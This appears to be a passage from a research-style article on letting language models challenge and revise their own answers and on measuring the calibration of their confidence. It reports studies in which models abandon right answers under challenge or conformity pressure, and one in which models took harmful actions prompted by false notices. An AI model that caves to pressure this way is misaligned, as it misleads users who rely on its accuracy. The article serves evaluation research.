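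The results don't show that the challenge itself caused the improvement. Models gave their first answer without writing any reasoning, so the long reply to the challenge was their first chance to work through the question. Lee didn't test models that reasoned before their first answer, or models that reconsidered without being challenged. A model that has already reasoned at length may gain much less from a challenge.

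#### Trying to stop only the bad changes

Lee also used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, to make models keep their right answers. At one setting, steering made Qwen3-4B less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Its cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero and its correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, while its accuracy didn't change. In OLMo-2, steering worked no better than adding a random pattern.

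Applying the steering only when a predictor classified the first answer as right raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas a perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9. The gain was small even though the real predictors had an AUROC of up to 0.81, which is good by the standards of most confidence measures.

Most of these steering tests did not let the model reply freely, so their results may not apply to models that can finish their reasoning. Another of Lee's tests suggests they don't. When replies were short, a detector trained to recognise which wrong answers a model would change also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, but when replies were long, it added nothing to predictions based on the model's confidence. Correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones may therefore become separate behaviours once a model has room to reason.

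All four models were small (at most 8 billion parameters) and ran at reduced numerical precision without a reasoning mode switched on. Lee used only multiple-choice questions and one challenge, which gave no argument. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that a written argument for a wrong option can make models abandon right answers far more often.

### The break-even rule

Let a be the model's accuracy before revision, c its correction rate and k its cave rate. The model starts with a share 1 − a of wrong answers and corrects c of them, which adds (1 − a)c to its accuracy. It abandons k of its right answers, which subtracts ak. The change in accuracy is therefore

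(1 − a)c − ak.

This is positive when c is greater than a(c + k), so revision helps only if a is below c/(c + k), which Lee calls the break-even accuracy.

With long replies on ARC, Qwen3-4B corrected 70 of its 141 wrong answers (c = 0.496) and abandoned 31 of its 859 right ones (k = 0.036). This raised its accuracy by 3.9 points, from 85.9% to 89.8%. At these rates, revision improves accuracy if the model starts below c/(c + k), or 93.2%.

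For OLMo-2 on the same kind of question, c is 0.368 and k is 0.128, so the break-even accuracy is 74.2%. The model started slightly higher, at 76.6%. Over 500 questions, it corrected 43 wrong answers and abandoned 49 right ones, an estimated loss of 1.2 percentage points in accuracy. The margin of error runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 2.4, so the true effect could be a loss or a gain.

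#### Why accurate models have more to lose

A model that revises its answers at the same rates on two sets of questions can gain accuracy on one and lose it on the other. The next table shows the effect of applying Qwen3-4B's rates on MMLU (43.2% and 13.6%) to 1,000 answers at different levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy before revision | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
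|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 216 | 68 | +14.8 points |
| 66% | 147 | 90 | +5.7 points |
| 76% | 104 | 103 | about 0 |
| 90% | 43 | 122 | −7.9 points |
| 95% | 22 | 129 | −10.8 points |

A model with 90% accuracy gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so revising its answers raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than nine times the share of right answers it abandons. At 95% accuracy, the first share must be more than 19 times the second. Even if the model corrected every mistake, it would then lose accuracy if it abandoned more than 5.3% of its right answers.

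Real models show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers on up to three sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B on yes-or-no reading questions both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model abandoned 19.1% of its right answers, while the 70B model abandoned only 5.4%. But the 8B model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points and the 70B model's fell by 1.1, because they had started at 17.4% and 89.3% respectively.

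Conversely, a model that abandons right answers at a higher rate than it corrects wrong ones can still become more accurate if it starts with few right answers. Results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers to expert-level questions and abandoned 27% of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 35.4%, though that could be chance.

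The rates at which a model abandons right answers and corrects wrong ones may differ for a more accurate model. It may abandon fewer right answers, but its remaining mistakes are probably harder to correct. Both rates therefore have to be measured again for each new model or kind of question.

The rule also applies to groups of answers within a test. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct MMLU answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. If more than about 90% of all its answers at that confidence level were correct, revising them would have lowered the group's accuracy even if it had fixed every wrong answer.

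#### Finding an error is only half of a correction

A model can be good at choosing which answers to revise and still not become more accurate, because every right answer it changes becomes wrong, while a wrong answer it changes may still be wrong. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on four-option questions and picks the right option a third of the time when it changes a wrong answer. It would have to change wrong answers at 12 times the rate it changes right ones to stay at 80%.

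In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on questions with objective answers, but their accuracy barely changed. One model's accuracy went from 75.0% to 74.1%, and reached only 77.6% when the researchers used the answer key to guide the revision. Similarly, in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors but corrected only 27%.

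#### Revising again and again

If both rates stay the same from round to round, repeated revision moves a model's accuracy toward the break-even accuracy, whatever its initial accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived this result and found that it closely fitted five rounds of revision by eight models. Each round multiplies the distance from the break-even accuracy by 1 − c − k.

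For Qwen3-4B on ARC, that factor is 0.468. Its accuracy would rise from 85.9% to 89.8% after one round and 91.6% after two, and would approach 93.2% with further rounds. A model that started at 97% with the same rates would fall towards 93.2%.

The rates may change from round to round. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers with 70% to 87% accuracy and corrected more wrong answers than they spoiled right ones. But over successive rounds they became worse at recognising the right answers still under review. The first round may therefore bring most of the benefit, and later rounds may risk making right answers wrong.

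### Three ways to use the criticism

A system can let the model revise freely, let it revise only when a check finds an error, or keep the answer and use the objections to adjust the confidence.

#### Revising freely

Free revision suits tasks on which the model often fails and has a good chance of fixing its mistakes, but it is risky on other tasks. In Zhang's tests, free revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation.

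The wording of the request affects how much a model overcorrects its answers. Zhang gave 11 models five versions of the request on the same reading questions, always starting from the same first answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and instructions that pushed models to switch added more new errors than corrections. In an extreme case, Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 play Codenames, a game of one-word clues. Given a chance to reconsider, it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

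#### Revising only on a checkable error

Some problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. One example is choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true, because anyone can test a solution by substituting the values. When Stav and colleagues let five models revise their solutions to this task, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems, but on harder reasoning and expert-level questions that rate reached 13.25%.

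Telling a model to change its answer only for a concrete error doesn't verify that there is one. The model still judges what counts as an error, so it can accept a mistaken objection. When Zhang used such an instruction on school mathematics, OLMo-3 7B kept every answer, although 60% of them were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B chose to change 731 of about 1,300 answers, and Qwen2.5 32B became slightly less accurate.

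A calculator, a program's tests or a reliable source provides a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Where none exists, another model can review the answer. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* compared reviewers of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers to 100 olympiad problems, 52 of which were correct. When Gemini reviewed its own answers, it rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the right ones. gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, rejected 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones.

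After revision, accuracy was 58% with self-review and 64% with the outside reviewer. Only the gain with the outside reviewer was statistically significant, and the difference between the two reviewers was not. Self-review did little damage mainly because Gemini kept its answer in 15 of the 18 cases where it had wrongly rejected a correct one. In the other three, it changed the correct answer to a wrong one. The outside reviewer may look more careful than it was, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as approval.

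The break-even rule explains why this kind of selection helps. The model can change only rejected answers, so the rule depends on the accuracy of that group, which is lower than the overall accuracy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and that, when revising, the model corrects 40% of the wrong answers and spoils 8% of the right ones. The last two rows use the rejection rates from the olympiad problems.

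| What the model revises | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Every answer | 40 | 72 | 868 |
| Answers it rejects itself | 34 | 25 | 909 |
| Answers an outside reviewer rejects | 22 | 1 | 921 |

The outside reviewer misses many errors but produces the best result because it accepts almost all the right answers. In practice, how often the model corrects a wrong answer or abandons a right one would also depend on which answers the reviewer rejected and how well it explained the fault.

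Larger tests of selective revision also found gains. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), models retried only the 877 of 1,920 answers in which a review had found a defect, and overall accuracy rose from 80.0% to 88.5% with detailed feedback. But the study didn't test retrying those answers without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tested a method that intervened during the reasoning whenever it detected an error. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 points on the answers it flagged and didn't measurably change on the others.

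A system can also learn a rule for when to revise, based on features of the first answer such as its confidence. Zhang found that free revision lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the reading questions from 80.8% to 72.3%, while a learned rule raised it to 86.0%. But on the questions about causes, free revision raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the learned rule left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every rule was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on.

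#### Keeping the answer and adjusting the confidence

If the answer is fixed, objections can't change it from right to wrong. The reviews by Mei and colleagues worked this way. This design is useful when someone can act on the confidence, for example by sending doubtful answers to a person. If the system passes on only the answer, the objections have no effect.

A model that isn't allowed to change its answer after criticism can't correct the mistakes it finds. Koriat and colleagues' four-box table would have lost most of its benefit under this restriction.

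A model that loses confidence in its answer should switch only if a particular rival becomes more likely than the original. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 80%, then finds a serious objection and lowers that to 40%. If the three rival answers have probabilities of 25%, 20% and 15%, the original is still the best choice, even though it is probably wrong.

If a model is already accurate and has no reliable way to check its work, the safest default is to keep the answer and adjust the confidence. If the objections point to one rival answer, the system can report both answers with a probability for each. A checkable error is a good reason to revise at once, provided the corrected answer passes the same check.

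## Testing whether the counterargument step helped

Anyone adding a counterargument step should test it on the kind of questions the system will face, because published results can't show whether it will help with a particular model and task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that the value of having a model check its own answers depends on the task, the model family, the prompt wording and the choice of baseline.

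### A test with four versions

The test uses one set of first answers and varies only what happens between the first answer and the final confidence.

1. Collect several hundred questions with known answers.
2. Ask the model each question once, and save its answer and its stated confidence.
3. Start four separate conversations from each saved answer. One goes straight to the final confidence. The others first ask for reasons the answer may be right, ask for reasons it may be wrong, or add neutral text as long as the objections.
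4. In all four, ask in the same words for the probability that the original answer is right. Don't let the model change its answer.
5. Repeat the test with at least two other wordings of each request.
6. For each question, compare the confidence after objections with the confidence in the other three versions. Average the differences separately for right and wrong answers.

Each comparison tests a different explanation for a change in confidence.

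| Compare objections with | Explanation this tests |
|---|---|
| No step, only a second request for confidence | The change comes from asking twice |
| Supporting reasons | The change comes from any further thought about the answer |
| Neutral text of equal length | The change comes from a longer conversation |

The version without the counterargument step still needs the second request, because asking a model for a judgment can change its behaviour. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave five models false notices that asked for actions such as payments. When the researchers stopped asking the models to rate each notice's credibility first, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points.

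The 1980 experiments used supporting reasons as a control. This control matters at least as much with models, because their confidence often rises when they reason before answering. If supporting reasons and objections have the same effect, the direction of the argument made no difference.

The neutral text is necessary because irrelevant text can raise or lower confidence. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), two models judged how large the error in an electricity forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation of the forecast, 3.95 with a real one, and 3.90 with one written for a different forecast. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The rise with the irrelevant explanation narrowly missed statistical significance, but without that control, the researchers might have credited the whole increase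 from 3.81 to 3.95 to the real explanation's content.

Kanaan and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction when models rated the credibility of texts. An unrelated message made Gemma 2 27B more sceptical of both genuine information and model-written narratives, and slightly worse at telling them apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, an unrelated message increased scepticism about as much as messages containing examples of misleading text, and none of these messages changed AUROC by more than 0.005.

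The length of a text can affect a model's confidence even when the text is relevant. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that models became more overconfident when they had a larger budget for reasoning. To control for length, researchers can generate the objections first, then have the model write the same amount about an unrelated subject. Objections to a different question make a stricter control because they also contain wording that expresses doubt.

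Many existing tests lack one of these controls. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes several recent tests of how models respond to pressure. Some don't include a comparison without pressure, and others don't have the model commit to an answer first.

#### Keeping the answer the same

The final request should repeat the answer exactly as the model wrote it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open-weight models correct answers in two accepted forms, and the choice of form changed stated confidence by 11 points on average. Giving models their own answers back changed their confidence by at most about two points, so repeating the answer causes little distortion. The answer should also appear in the model's own message in every version of the test, since models tend to be more confident in answers that seem to be theirs.

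Token probabilities are harder to use in this test. When Kim and Kang kept the answers the same and changed only the text before them, the average token probability was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had produced the answer. Objections also change the text before the answer, so a shift in token probability may have little to do with the objections' content.

### Why one measure misleads

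Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 90% confidence in every answer. The table compares this with two possible results of a counterargument step.

| Confidence after the step | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer (no change) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 85% on right answers, 50% on wrong ones | 0.255 | 0.09 | 1 |

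Giving every answer 70% confidence produces the best ECE, and the confidences in the last row produce the worst. But if a system sends every answer below 80% confidence to a person for checking, that person has to check all 100 answers in the first case and only the 30 wrong ones in the second.

ECE is high in the last row because confidence is 15 points too low on right answers and 50 points too high on wrong ones. Rescaling can fix this by converting 85% to 100% and 50% to 0%, which brings both ECE and the Brier score to zero. Rescaling could also have lowered every 90% confidence to 70% without the model raising any objections. A fair test therefore also rescales the confidences given without the counterargument step, using a separate set of questions to fit the rescaling, and checks whether confidences given after objections are still better.

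AUROC alone can mislead too. If the model stated 99% confidence on right answers and 98% on wrong ones, AUROC would be 1, but ECE would be 0.30 and the Brier score 0.29.

Average changes in confidence have the same weakness. An average drop of 10 points across the 100 answers could come from a useful 33-point drop on the wrong answers alone, or from an unhelpful 14-point drop on the right answers alone.

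#### Better calibration without more information

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) found in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* that prompts could improve calibration without making confidence more informative. They had 12 open-weight models judge whether one variable directly causes another and state their confidence. For example, exposure to a virus leads to a positive test only through infection, so the correct answer is no. The five prompts gave the models different amounts of help, such as definitions, worked examples or a request for brief reasoning, but none asked for objections.

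Adding definitions lowered Ministral 8B's ECE from 0.387 to 0.131 on a set of lung disease variables, but its AUROC stayed at 0.50. Asking for brief reasoning lowered Gemma 4 E4B's ECE from 0.548 to 0.037 on a set of liver disease variables. Its AUROC rose from 0.13 to 0.42, but wrong answers still tended to get higher confidence than right ones. These ECE figures aren't comparable with ordinary ones because the study squares each gap between confidence and accuracy.

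Both examples have other explanations, because the study didn't hold the answers or the wording of the confidence request constant. Ministral's errors fell from about 28 to 17 of the 42 pairs, which probably explains most of its improvement in ECE. Gemma's original prompt called for its confidence "that A directly causes B", so a model that answered no and gave a direct cause a 5% chance would count as only 5% confident in its answer. The prompt that requested reasoning called simply for a confidence, so Gemma's improvement may largely come from the clearer wording.

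In the bug-hunting experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, every reviewer judged the same patches, so GPT-5.2-Codex's results are a cleaner example of better calibration without more information.

### How much the wording alone matters

Rewording the confidence request can have as large an effect as adding a counterargument step. Meyer and colleagues found that equivalent wordings changed discrimination as well as individual confidence scores. A paraphrase raised AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 for DeepSeek Flash, while two new wordings lowered it from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909 for Claude Sonnet 5. If a counterargument step raises AUROC by 0.03 in a test that uses only one wording, the gain could be due to the wording.

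The request for a confidence seems to need more careful wording than the original question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scored how stable a model's stated confidence was across rewordings of the prompt. The score averaged 0.986 for rewordings of the request for an answer and 0.913 for rewordings of the request for a confidence.

Wording can also change the apparent size of an effect. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested how much more often models chose an answer when the prompt asserted it. The increase was 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 percentage points, depending on the phrasing. In a smaller test in Twi, a Ghanaian language, a paraphrase cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the suggested answer from 70.8% to 4.2%.

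Some models are more consistent. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two equivalent ways on 100 questions and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the two sets of figures. However, a high correlation doesn't rule out a general shift. If one wording lowered every figure by ten points, the correlation would still be perfect.

The test needs several prompt wordings because a single wording can push every figure in the same direction, and adding questions doesn't fix that. If objections help with one wording and hurt with another, the result shows little about objections in general, though someone who will use only one wording can still choose the better one.

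Repeated runs with the same wording can differ too. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says repeat runs are necessary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. It also warns that some services reuse a stored response when they receive the same request again, which makes a model look more consistent than it is.

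#### Enough wrong answers, correctly marked

The number of wrong answers usually limits what a test can detect. Suppose the change in confidence has a standard deviation of 10 points across answers. With 70 right and 30 wrong answers, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups' average changes is about 4.3 points. With ten times as many questions, it is about 1.4 points. To compare versions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a paired test for Brier scores. For ECE, which has no value for a single answer, they resampled the data repeatedly to get a margin of error.

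Errors in the answer key can also distort the result. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Claude's 12 were correct. If a model gives a correct answer with 95% confidence and the key marks it wrong, the model looks overconfident. A counterargument step that lowered its confidence in that answer would then appear to help, even though it had made the confidence less accurate.

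### Four failures and what to change

Each of these failures leaves a different pattern in the results.

| Failure | How it appears | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform drop | Confidence falls about equally on right and wrong answers, and AUROC stays the same | Remove the step and rescale the ordinary confidence, or ask for a probability for each rival answer |
| Inflation after weak objections | Confidence in wrong answers rises more than it does with neutral text or a second request | Let the model reply that it found no serious objection, and don't ask it to rebut the ones it finds |
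| Caving on right answers | When the model may revise, it abandons right answers and accuracy falls | Keep the answer fixed, or allow a change only when an outside check finds an error |
| Objections that only qualify the supporting reason | Most objections could be true without making the answer wrong | Ask for the best case for a specific rival answer, and don't ask for supporting reasons |

A rise in confidence after objections can be justified. If confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones, the model has probably learned something from looking for objections. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answers against criticism did not become less confident, and models that changed their minds usually became much more confident. Many of those changes were improvements, since debate corrected 577 wrong answers that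 had started above 90% confidence. A rise on wrong answers that the model keeps is more worrying. Reading those conversations can show whether the rise followed objections that the model easily dismissed.

The main test can't detect caving because it holds the answer fixed. If the finished system will let the model revise its answer, the test needs a second run that allows this too. That run should measure the cave rate and the correction rate separately, since the break-even rule depends on both. *Certainty robustness* (2026) also scores justified changes differently from unjustified ones. In *Not One Belief*, challenges that offered no rival answer made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones.

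A model's final confidence often doesn't show that it was swayed into changing its answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined cases in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one under the influence of other answers. The models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.90 before switching and the wrong one 0.92 afterward. The second run should therefore also collect the model's probability for its original answer.

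A reader can find objections that only qualify the supporting reason by checking a sample of 50 and asking whether each answer could still be right if the objection were true. The reader shouldn't know which answers were right. If a model says that Wellington became the capital in 1865, the objection "the move took some time" only qualifies the answer. The answer would be wrong if the objection "the capital moved when Parliament met there in 1862" were true. Koriat and colleagues found that people wrote objections of the first, weaker kind when they also had to write a supporting reason.

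After any change, the step should be tested on new questions, because someone who tries five useless changes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work, has a 23% chance of seeing at least one apparent success.
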